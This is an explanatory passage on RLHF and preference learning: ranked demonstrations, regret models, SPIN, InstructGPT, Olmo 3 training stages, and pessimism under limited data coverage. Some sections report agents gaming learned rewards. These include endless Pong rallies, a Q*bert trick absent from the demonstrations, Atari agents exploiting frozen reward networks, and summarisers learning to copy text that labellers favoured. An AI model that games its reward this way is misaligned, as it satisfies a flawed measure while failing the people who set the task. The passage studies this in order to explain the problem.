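In one variation directly relevant to offline learning, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents performed poorly. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. As the agent improved, it reached situations unlike those in the early clips, and the reward network had learned only part of what mattered in these new situations. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns.

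### Going beyond the best demonstration

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, got good results from a fixed set of comparisons. Their method, T-REX, starts with a few demonstrations ranked from worst to best. For each of eight Atari games, they used 12 demonstrations from a partly trained agent, taken at different stages of its training and ranked by true score.

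Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, so the team cut them into shorter snippets. They drew 6,000 pairs of snippets for most games and labelled each pair by the rank of the demonstrations it came from. They then used the Bradley–Terry loss to train a network to score the screen images, with the game's own score hidden. Finally, they trained a new agent for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward. The reward was learned from offline data, but the policy was optimised online, as in RLHF with PPO.

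T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table compares T-REX on six of these games with a form of behaviour cloning that learns from the screen images alone.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
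| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |

The trained agents' scores are averages from the best of three training runs, which inflates them somewhat, but most of the gaps are too large for this to explain.

Learning from ranked demonstrations can produce a policy better than the best demonstration, because the ranking indicates what counts as improvement. Suppose three demonstrations show a robot walking at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and the faster ones are ranked higher. A policy trained to imitate all three averages 2 metres per second. A reward network that fits the ranking using speed will probably score 5 metres per second above 3, although no demonstration was that fast. Reinforcement learning can then search for a policy that reaches that speed.

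This works only if whatever separates good demonstrations from bad ones also separates good behaviour from bad outside the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games with no clear winner, presumably because the better of the losing players kept the ball in play for longer. In Hero, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly and the agent scored nothing. The huge score in Q*bert is weak evidence for extrapolation, because the learned reward was inaccurate there too. The agent got that score by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations.

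T-REX worked despite some errors in the ranking. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. For eight Atari games, paid workers judged the demonstrations from videos. Their majority labels agreed with the true scores for only 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the games.

Fixed comparisons probably worked better for T-REX than in the Pong experiment of Christiano and colleagues because the T-REX demonstrations came from many stages of training and showed how behaviour improved. The early Pong clips all came from an agent that had barely begun to learn. Neither dataset guarantees an accurate reward for behaviour outside it.

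### What are people comparing?

Adding up the rewards in a clip assumes that people judge only what happens during it, an assumption Knox and colleagues think is usually wrong. For example, the agent that loses 1 point per step might start two clips five steps from the goal, moving two steps towards it in the first and two steps away in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split, but most people would surely prefer the first.

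Their alternative is the *regret* model, in which people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When actions have certain results,

regret = V*(start) − (R + V*(end)),

where V*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s onwards. At the start, V* is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model uses the same logistic formula with regrets in place of rewards, and it predicts that the first clip wins 98% of the time.

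The two models also treat luck differently. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a gamble that succeeds 10% of the time and is a bad bet on average. In the paper's small dataset, three of the five clips of the gamble happen to show a win. People who judge by outcome prefer those clips, so fitting summed rewards credits the decision to gamble with part of the win. Under the regret model, the decision to gamble is equally bad whether it wins or loses. Gao and colleagues instead let the reward for an action depend on what happened next, then average that reward over likely outcomes, which they estimate from unlabelled data.

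Knox and colleagues tested which model describes people better by teaching online workers a delivery game on a grid, with rewards explained as dollars, and asking them to compare short clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for random guessing, which means they typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model described people better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is easier on a small grid than in a field where they lack expertise.

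In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) suggest why methods based on summed rewards have worked so well, even if people judge by regret. Fitting summed rewards to regret-based judgements recovers the *optimal advantage*, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one available. In the grid example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still finds the shortest path, and often learns faster because it can tell immediately whether each step was a mistake. The substitution is exact only if the learned advantages are exact. With small errors, going round in circles may earn a positive total, and the agent may never finish the task.

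The two models make the same predictions when comparing single responses to a prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the regret of a response is the reward of the best possible response minus its own. In the running example, A, B and C have regrets of 0, 1 and 2. The regrets of A and B differ by 1, as their rewards do, so both models predict that A wins 73% of the time.

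The same dispute arises in conversations, where one response affects what the user writes next. A clarifying question may be of little use in itself but lead to a much better answer later, so a labeller who thinks ahead may prefer it to a hasty guess. Standard RLHF maximises the score of each response without counting later turns. This is short-sighted if the score is a reward. If the score is an advantage, it already accounts for later turns, and Knox and colleagues argue that this interpretation makes better sense of current practice, though the code is the same either way. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses the regret model to train a policy without a reward model.

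Another assumption, which applies even to single responses, is that one score per response can explain everyone's choices. Swamy and colleagues note that this is unreasonable when developers pool comparisons from many people. Suppose a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

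### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that a demonstrator seems to be pursuing. The data alone cannot settle it. As Brown and colleagues point out, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every set of demonstrations. The maximum-entropy version of the method adds an assumption about how people choose. For a single response, it takes the probability that a person writes y to be

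P(y | x) = exp r(x, y) / Σ exp r(x, y′),

where the sum runs over every possible response y′. Better responses are more common, but people sometimes write worse ones.

Zhu and colleagues use this formula to put demonstrations and comparisons in one framework. It describes the first step of the Plackett–Luce model, choosing a favourite from a set. The set contains two responses in a comparison and every response the person could have written in a demonstration, so maximum likelihood can infer a reward from either kind of data. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations are difficult to use in practice because the formula requires knowing all the available choices. For text, these include every possible string of tokens, whereas a comparison needs only the two responses shown.

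The two kinds of data can also give different answers. In the running example, people write A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The formula turns these into a gap of ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22, between A and B. That gap predicts that A wins 56% of comparisons, but labellers choose it 73% of the time. B scores too close to A because people write B often, and the formula uses frequency as a measure of quality.

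The inferred reward also doesn't improve on imitation here. Putting it back into the formula gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which SFT would have learned directly. Inverse reinforcement learning is more useful when a simple reward can explain behaviour across many situations. For example, a driver's choices on familiar roads can reveal preferences that also apply on new ones.

### Demonstrations as winning responses

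Demonstrations can also serve as comparisons if we assume that a person's behaviour is always better than the learner's. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes earlier work on control that added human demonstrations to the preference data on this assumption. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method for language models based on the same assumption.

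SPIN starts with a model that has already undergone SFT. The model writes its own response to each prompt in the SFT data, and training treats the human response as the winner and the model's as the loser. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, so raising the winner's score makes the new model more likely to produce it. Training uses the logistic loss from the Bradley–Terry model. The new model then writes fresh responses and the process repeats. Chen and colleagues prove that the model stops changing only when its responses have the same distribution as the human ones.

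Using 50,000 prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model's original SFT data, SPIN raised the model's average on a standard set of benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The model's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, rose from 5.94 to 6.78. Further SFT on the same data brought no improvement or made the scores worse.

Swamy and colleagues prove a result that makes this gain harder to interpret. They replace the logistic loss with a linear one, which simply raises the average score of the human responses and lowers that of responses sampled from the current model. The first part is ordinary SFT. The second part cancels out on average, because a model's probabilities always add up to 1. Suppose a small update would move 0.01 of probability from B to A. In proportion to their current probabilities, A rises by 0.01/0.5 and B falls by 0.01/0.4. The model writes A half of the time and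 B 40% of the time, so the average change over its own responses is

0.5 × (0.01/0.5) − 0.4 × (0.01/0.4) = 0.

Lowering the score of the model's own responses therefore has no effect in expectation, and linear SPIN is the same as SFT.

Unlike this version, the original SPIN takes its losing responses from a frozen earlier model and uses a logistic loss, which gives most weight to pairs that the new model does not yet separate well. Chen and colleagues chose that loss because training with a linear one could push the scores of the losing responses down without limit. SPIN has the same data and the same ideal end point as SFT, so its benchmark gains probably come from these differences in how training proceeds.

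In the running example, the assumption leaves out labellers' preference for A over B. The SFT model already matches the human writers, so a writer's A is paired with the model's B in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of SPIN's pairs, and a writer's B is paired with the model's A in another 20%. SPIN counts the first group as wins for A and the second as wins for B, which implies that the two answers are equally good, but labellers who read both would choose A 73% of the time.

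## Why demonstrations come first and preferences second

Comparisons can only rank behaviour that a person or a model has already produced. Standard RLHF therefore trains the model to imitate demonstrations first and uses comparisons afterwards.

Reversing the order would waste the comparisons, because SFT would pull the model back towards the demonstrators' mix of answers. Leaving out demonstrations is a more plausible alternative, and researchers have tried it in games and text.

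### Games where preferences alone fail

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added demonstrations to the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. They used nine Atari games and hid the score from the agent. Training had four steps:

1. The agent learned to imitate three to nine recorded episodes of an expert game tester.
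2. The agent played the game, and an annotator compared 500 pairs of clips, each 1.7 seconds long.
3. A reward network learned from those labels.
4. The agent trained for 50 million steps on the learned reward, while the annotator labelled another 6,300 pairs and the network kept learning.

Other runs used half, a quarter or a sixth of the 6,800 labels. In most runs the labeller was a program that chose the clip with more points, so the results mainly show what comparisons can achieve when the labels are consistent.

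The table gives approximate final scores for eight of the games with all 6,800 labels. In the last column, the agent also learned from automatic labels that ranked clips of the demonstrations above clips of its own early play.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Preferences alone | Demonstrations and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | No progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | No progress | 52,000 |
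| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |

Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. An agent that starts from random play produces pairs of clips in which it earns no points, so the annotator has no reason to prefer either clip. Demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game where points are available. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, improved the results significantly.

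Demonstrations also provide more information per hour of human work. An annotator labels about 750 pairs an hour, and each label provides little more than one bit. A player chooses among 18 joystick actions 15 times a second and so provides up to 225,000 bits an hour, although most choices are predictable. The Montezuma's Revenge demonstrations took about 20 minutes of play, while 6,800 labels take about nine hours. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

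The paper also compares the full method with imitation alone and gives three counts of the games in which the full method won. It won in eight of the nine games, all but Private Eye, under at least some conditions; in seven with only about 1,000 comparisons, which matches the figure in the abstract; and in six under every condition tested. However, imitation alone was a weak competitor, and in six of the nine games the agent that learned from both sources still scored well below the demonstrator's average.

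Results with human annotators were similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues then used trained reward networks to train new agents without collecting more labels. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They learned behaviour that the network scored too highly, so the predicted reward rose while the true score fell. Lasting exploitation of the reward appeared only when the labels were frozen. When labelling continues during training, the annotator sees such behaviour and can mark it down.

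### Pretrained models without task demonstrations

A pretrained language model already writes fluently, so it starts from a better position than an untrained Atari agent. Ziegler and colleagues therefore ran most of their experiments without demonstrations of the task. They started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs.

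This worked well for style. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage of fiction, one cheerfully and the other with vivid description, and the starting model had already trained on novels. After 5,000 labels, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 labels made no clear difference.

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues used news articles and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts summarised by the users who wrote them. They collected 60,000 labels for each dataset and ran reinforcement learning both from the pretrained model and from one first trained on human-written summaries.

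| | From the pretrained model | After training on summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences copied, Reddit | 71% | 6% |
| Whole sentences copied, news | 98% | 30% |
| Accurate summaries, Reddit | 26 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Accurate summaries, news | 29 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Preferred by labellers, Reddit | 80% | 20% |
| Preferred by labellers, news | 74% | 26% |

These results may overstate the case for skipping the demonstrations, because labellers seem to have favoured copied text. On Reddit, they preferred the copying model's output to the human-written summaries 96% of the time, and they preferred the first three sentences of the post to the copying model's output 55% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The original model sometimes copied, the copied sentences were usually true, and reinforcement learning made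 copying more common. Starting from human summaries led to a different style, with paraphrases that were often wrong.

The same study compared labels gathered during training with labels gathered entirely beforehand. For style, labellers had no clear preference between the resulting models. For summaries, they preferred the model whose labels were gathered during training, 65% of the time for news and either 71% (in the paper's introduction) or 64% (in its results table) for Reddit.

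A gap is plausible because, as in the Pong experiment of Christiano and colleagues, the policy moves away from the examples that the reward model learned from. Style is probably less affected because the reward model needs so few examples to learn it. But the size of the gap is uncertain. In the same evaluations, a model trained with 60,000 Reddit labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40% of the time, so differences between individual runs were evidently large. Later experiments test the advantage of fresh data more carefully.

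Collecting labels during training was also difficult. Labellers had to respond quickly, and poor work often went unnoticed until a run had finished. A bug in data collection, reward training or policy training would stop all three. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that future projects should collect labels in large batches and train the policy on a fixed reward model between batches.

### Labels in batches

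In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) first trained models on demonstrations, using a filtered set of about 123,000 Reddit posts and their summaries. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons in batches, retraining the models as the labels accumulated. They call this setting offline, but new batches could include summaries from the latest policy, so the schedule resembles iterative DPO more than training on a single fixed dataset.

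People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. They gave a perfect score of 7 out of 7 to 45% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model and to 20% of those from a supervised model of the same size.

The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of the gap between the two 6.7-billion-parameter models. Even after a correction for length, people preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the human ones about 65% of the time.

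The comparison also does not show that an hour spent comparing summaries teaches a model more than an hour spent writing them. Reddit users had already written the summaries used as demonstrations, while paid workers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries. Stiennon and colleagues say cost kept them from collecting an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

The improvement over the earlier summaries cannot be attributed to batching alone, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models, started from supervised training, and trained and monitored their labellers closely. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

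### From summaries to general requests

InstructGPT applied the same order to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang and colleagues used these training prompts:

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Human work on the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | Writing an answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranking four to nine outputs |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | None |

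Ranking four outputs for a prompt gives 6 pairs, and ranking nine gives 36, so 33,207 prompts yield roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

Labellers wrote most of the SFT prompts because customers seldom gave GPT-3 direct instructions. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on demonstrations alone and released it as a beta in early 2021. Customers then began sending it instructions, and these made up most of the prompts for the later stages. The demonstrations helped OpenAI collect realistic prompts as well as improve the model's answers.

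Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when comparing them with GPT-3's, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a few worked examples in its prompt. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of the full-size GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

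Those figures combine the effects of demonstrations and preferences. The best test of the later stages is the comparison between InstructGPT and the full-size SFT model, which InstructGPT won 73% of the time. As with the Reddit summaries, much more human work had gone into the winner, so the result shows that preferences add something to demonstrations, but not that they are a better use of labellers' time.

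The later PPO stage made the model worse at several standard language tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pretraining updates into PPO.

### What the demonstrations are for

Demonstrations do at least four jobs in these systems, and the evidence for some is much stronger than for others.

The best-supported job of demonstrations is to *start the policy where good behaviour is likely*. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour the policy produces. Suppose that, before SFT, the model in the running example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.001, 0.004 and 0.995. It then writes the good answer, A, about once in 1,000 attempts, compared with once in two after SFT. The Atari study gives the most direct evidence for this job because it compares runs with and without demonstrations. The copied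 summaries add evidence that the starting point affects which kind of good answer reinforcement learning finds.

However, the model that best imitates the demonstrations is not necessarily the best starting point for reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's SFT baseline was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but PPO started from a model trained for only two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in because this helped PPO.

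Demonstrations also help produce responses worth comparing. In this example, 99% of pairs from the pretrained model would compare C with C, and only one in 500 would compare A with something else. After SFT, half of the pairs would include A and a worse answer. Stiennon and colleagues used their supervised models to generate the first summaries for comparison, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons also came from supervised models. The Atari results fit this explanation but cannot separate it from the first job, because removing the demonstrations made both the starting policy and the early clips worse.

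A third use of demonstrations is to *initialise the reward model*, but the evidence that this helps is weak. Stiennon and colleagues started their reward model from the supervised model, while Ziegler and colleagues started theirs from the pretrained model. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results starting from GPT-3 or from their supervised model. A reward model for text needs language ability, which pretraining already provides. In Atari, copying the policy's weights into the reward network made training unstable.

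Finally, the model trained on demonstrations can serve as the reference policy for the KL penalty, as it did for Stiennon and colleagues and for InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues instead used their starting model, which had not been trained on demonstrations of the task. The penalty needs a sensible reference, but these studies do not show that the reference must come from demonstrations.

### When demonstrations hurt, or are missing

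Demonstrations lowered the score in Enduro, a racing game. The expert averaged 641, while agents trained on preferences alone reached 1,600. Ibarz and colleagues kept an imitation term in the training objective throughout, so the agent was still trained to copy the expert even when it could play better. When they gradually removed the term, the agent did better in Enduro but worse in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it still had much to learn from the expert.

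Weak demonstrations are not always harmful. The Pong expert lost by an average of eight points, yet agents learned to win by 19 with or without its demonstrations. In Breakout, the problem was that the automatic labels ranked the expert's clips above the agent's, even though the expert never used the strong tactic of tunnelling through the wall of bricks to bounce the ball behind it.

More recently, developers have trained language models by reinforcement learning without SFT. The reward usually comes from a program that checks whether a maths answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including several called RL-Zero, for which reinforcement learning starts directly from the base model, with no SFT or preference training.

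These models are only a partial counterexample, because the base model had already been trained on a good deal of material resembling demonstrations. After general pretraining, it was trained on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and other skills. The developers included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare it for later stages. Although RL-Zero skips the SFT stage, the model has still learned by imitating worked answers.

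Some preparation of this kind is important when the reward is simply right or wrong. Suppose training samples eight answers to each problem and reinforces the correct ones. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one correct answer on 57% of problems. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time does so on only 0.8%, so nearly all of the computation produces no useful signal. Verma credits the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that reward alone can develop reasoning, but still advises people working with one or a few processors to get SFT right first.

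### Recipes in 2025 and 2026

The main Olmo 3 reasoning model, Think, is trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, with programs checking answers where the task allows. Its 32-billion-parameter version trained on about 2.25 million SFT examples. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated many of the answers and the reasoning that leads to them, so these demonstrations are rarely text that a person wrote for the purpose. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of the same model family, reports about 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

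The scores after each stage show what that stage contributed. The last column comes from Olmo 3.1, which extended the reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Test | SFT | After DPO | After RL | After longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
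| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

SFT produced most of the final maths and programming performance. DPO then improved three of the four scores. Ettinger and colleagues found that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, so preference training also helped prepare the model for the next stage. In InstructGPT, by contrast, preferences defined the reward for the final stage.

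The companion model, Instruct, answers without writing out its reasoning first. It starts from Think's SFT model and is trained on about 2.2 million further examples with the reasoning removed, then with DPO and reinforcement learning. A GPT model judged some of its roughly 260,000 preference pairs, so AI systems can supply both the demonstrations and the preferences.

Hassid and colleagues describe a similar use of SFT in other recent models, where developers use it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on valuable tasks such as software engineering. The reinforcement learning stage can now involve thousands of training environments and hundreds of billions of tokens.

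Demonstrations have fewer uses when a program checks answers and gives the reward. Reinforcement learning then needs no reward model and no responses for people to compare. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also has no KL penalty, so it needs no reference policy. Demonstrations still matter because they give the model a reasonable chance of finding a correct answer.

Preferences remain useful for qualities that a program cannot easily check. DPO raised Olmo 3's chat score by 9.5 points. The score had fallen back to its SFT level by the end of the longer reinforcement learning run, while maths and instruction following kept improving.

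## Learning from a fixed dataset: coverage and pessimism

Every reward model has errors, but they do little harm until the model's scores are used to choose responses. Choosing by score favours responses whose scores are too high, and if no new labels arrive during training, nothing corrects these errors. This is the central problem of offline reinforcement learning, and RLHF has the same problem whenever developers collect comparisons once and then freeze the reward model.

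### Why optimisation favours overestimates

In the running example, suppose labellers compare A with B 100 times and A wins 73 times. They compare C with B only once, and C happens to win, which has a 27% chance of happening because C's true reward is 1 lower than B's. Fitting puts A's reward about 1 above B's. C has one win and no losses, so the fit keeps improving as C's reward rises. Suppose training stops when C's reward reaches 3. With B fixed at 0, the learned rewards of A, B and C are then 1, 0 and 3, while the true ones are 1, 0 and −1.

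A policy that maximises the learned reward always answers C. C has a learned reward of 3 but a true reward of −1, well below the 0.4 of the SFT model the policy started from. If labellers kept judging the policy's answers, C would lose most of its next comparisons, and after 100 of them its fitted reward would be close to −1. A fixed dataset gains no new comparisons, so C's learned reward stays at 3.

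A policy that selects responses for their high learned reward tends to pick overestimated ones, even without one unlucky label. Suppose many responses all have a true reward of 0, and their learned rewards have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest learned reward is about 1.5 on average among 10 responses, 2.5 among 100 and 3.2 among 1,000. Since the true reward is always 0, searching more responses only increases the overestimate.

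### Coverage

Whether such errors matter depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data include the behaviour of a good policy. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient,

C(π) = max d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a),

where d^π(s, a) is how often policy π takes action a in state s, μ(s, a) is the share of the data with that state and action, and the maximum runs over all states and actions. For single responses to one prompt, it is the largest value of π(y | x) / μ(y | x).

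In the example's 101 comparisons, A appears 100 times, B 101 times and C once, for a total of 202 responses. The coefficient is 202/100, or about 2, for the policy that always answers A, and 202 for the policy that always answers C.

Theorists use this coefficient in two assumptions, one much weaker than the other. The weaker one, *single-policy concentrability*, requires the coefficient to be finite for one policy, usually the best one. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the standard assumption in the field. *All-policy concentrability* requires a finite coefficient for every policy, and *Importance Weighted Actor-Critic for Optimal Conservative Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as the older convention. If labellers had never seen C, the example would still satisfy the first assumption but not the second.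 The weaker assumption suits real datasets better because they don't contain every possible mistake. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) showed that the weaker assumption can be enough, provided the learner can represent how the environment really works.

Coverage limits what a method can learn from a fixed dataset, however well it fits the data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys guarantees from 2018 to 2025 and finds that the number of samples needed is usually a product whose factors include coverage and the complexity of the problem. An online learner can improve coverage by exploring, but an offline learner is limited to the data it has. If the coverage coefficient is infinite, no method can reliably improve the policy without further assumptions.

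A language model gives every response some probability, so in theory the coverage coefficient is never infinite for responses sampled from it. However, Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that a reference policy can give every response a positive probability and still provide poor statistical coverage. For example, if the SFT model would write an excellent answer once in a million attempts, a dataset of 100,000 responses will probably not contain it.

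### Pessimism

*Pessimism* means scoring options lower where the data say little about them. In its simplest form, the learner replaces each estimated reward with a lower confidence bound,

L(y) = r̂(y) − b(y),

where r̂ is the fitted reward and b(y) is a margin wide enough that the true reward almost certainly lies within b(y) of the estimate. The policy then picks the response with the highest L.

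In the example, two standard errors are about 4.5/√n for a response compared n times with B, which gives a margin of 0.45 for A and 4.5 for C.

| Response | Comparisons with B | Learned reward | Margin | Lower bound | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1 |
| B | (reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The pessimistic policy answers A. It has learned nothing new about C, but it no longer treats one lucky win as strong evidence.

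To see why this works in general, let y* be the best response and ŷ the one the pessimistic policy picks. The true reward of ŷ is at least L(ŷ), which is at least L(y*) because ŷ has the highest lower bound. L(y*) is at least r(y*) − 2b(y*), so the policy loses at most 2b(y*). This loss bound depends only on how well the data cover the best response, so pessimistic methods need only single-policy coverage. A greedy policy, which maximises r̂ itself, can lose as much as b(y*) + b(ŷ), where ŷ is now the greedy choice and may be the response that the data cover worst.

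Pessimism can miss the best response when that response is rare in the dataset. If A had been the response with a single lucky comparison, its lower bound would have been −1.5 and the policy would have chosen B. A learner that can still collect labels should do the opposite and send its most uncertain responses to the labellers.

### When more comparisons do not help

The example has only 101 comparisons, so it would be natural to expect a larger dataset to solve the problem. Zhu and colleagues prove that it need not. They assume that the reward is linear,

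r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y),

where φ is a known list of d numbers describing the response and θ holds their unknown weights. In a language model, φ could be the output of the network's last hidden layer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fitted weights predict the reward gaps between the *compared* responses with a typical error of order √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons. On the data, then, the reward model converges to the truth.

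A policy that maximises the fitted reward can fall at least 0.1 short of the best possible reward on average, for any sample size. The proof uses four actions with two relevant features, where feature 1 has a true weight of −1 and feature 2 has a true weight of 0.1.

| Action | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

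Labellers compare actions 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons. These two actions differ only in feature 2, so the comparisons measure its weight precisely but provide no information about feature 1. In the remaining comparison, action 2 beats action 3 27% of the time. When that happens, the fit gives feature 1 a positive weight, and the greedy policy chooses action 1 or 2, both of which have a reward at least 1 lower than action 4. With a large n, the average loss is therefore about 0.27, and more comparisons of actions 1 and 2 would not reduce it. Zhu and colleagues derive a more conservative bound of 0.13, which is enough for the theorem. They state the result for every n above 1, but the proof as written covers n above 500.

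The pessimistic version subtracts a large margin from actions 1 and 2, because their rewards depend on the weight of feature 1. Action 4 depends only on feature 2, so its margin is small, and the policy chooses action 4 once n is large enough. The data cover action 4 even though no labeller judged it, because actions 1 and 2 differ by exactly the feature that action 4 has.

For linear rewards in general, the pessimistic policy's loss scales with √(d/n) times a measure of how poorly the data cover the best policy's features. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

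The counterexample is somewhat artificial because it has only one informative comparison, however large the dataset grows. If even 1% of labels went to actions 2 and 3, the greedy policy would eventually recover. But language has so many possible responses that some always lack labels, and a strong optimiser may move the policy towards them.

A more serious limit is the assumption that rewards are linear in fixed features. When Zhu and colleagues allow nonlinear rewards, their error bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data. Latham and Moharrami likewise warn that the usual confidence bound does not automatically apply to a neural reward model whose features change during training, so there is no ready-made b(y) for such a model. The constants in the bounds are also large when rewards have a wide range. A response whose reward is higher by 5 wins 99.3% of comparisons, and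 one whose reward is higher by 10 wins 99.995%, so telling the two gaps apart takes a great many labels.

### Comparing whole trajectories

Coverage becomes harder to achieve when people compare long trajectories instead of single actions. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this case with a pessimistic algorithm called FREEHAND:

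1. Fit a reward function to the comparisons by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best one.
3. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable function in that set, measured relative to a reference distribution of behaviour.

In the running example, suppose step 2 keeps any reward function whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the best. C's reward could then be as low as −1.9, because only one label contradicts a value that low, while A's could not be lower than about 0.56. With B as the reference, FREEHAND selects A. The reference is necessary because comparisons determine only differences between rewards. If the reference is the behaviour in the dataset, the theory also guarantees, with high probability, a policy at least as good as that behaviour.

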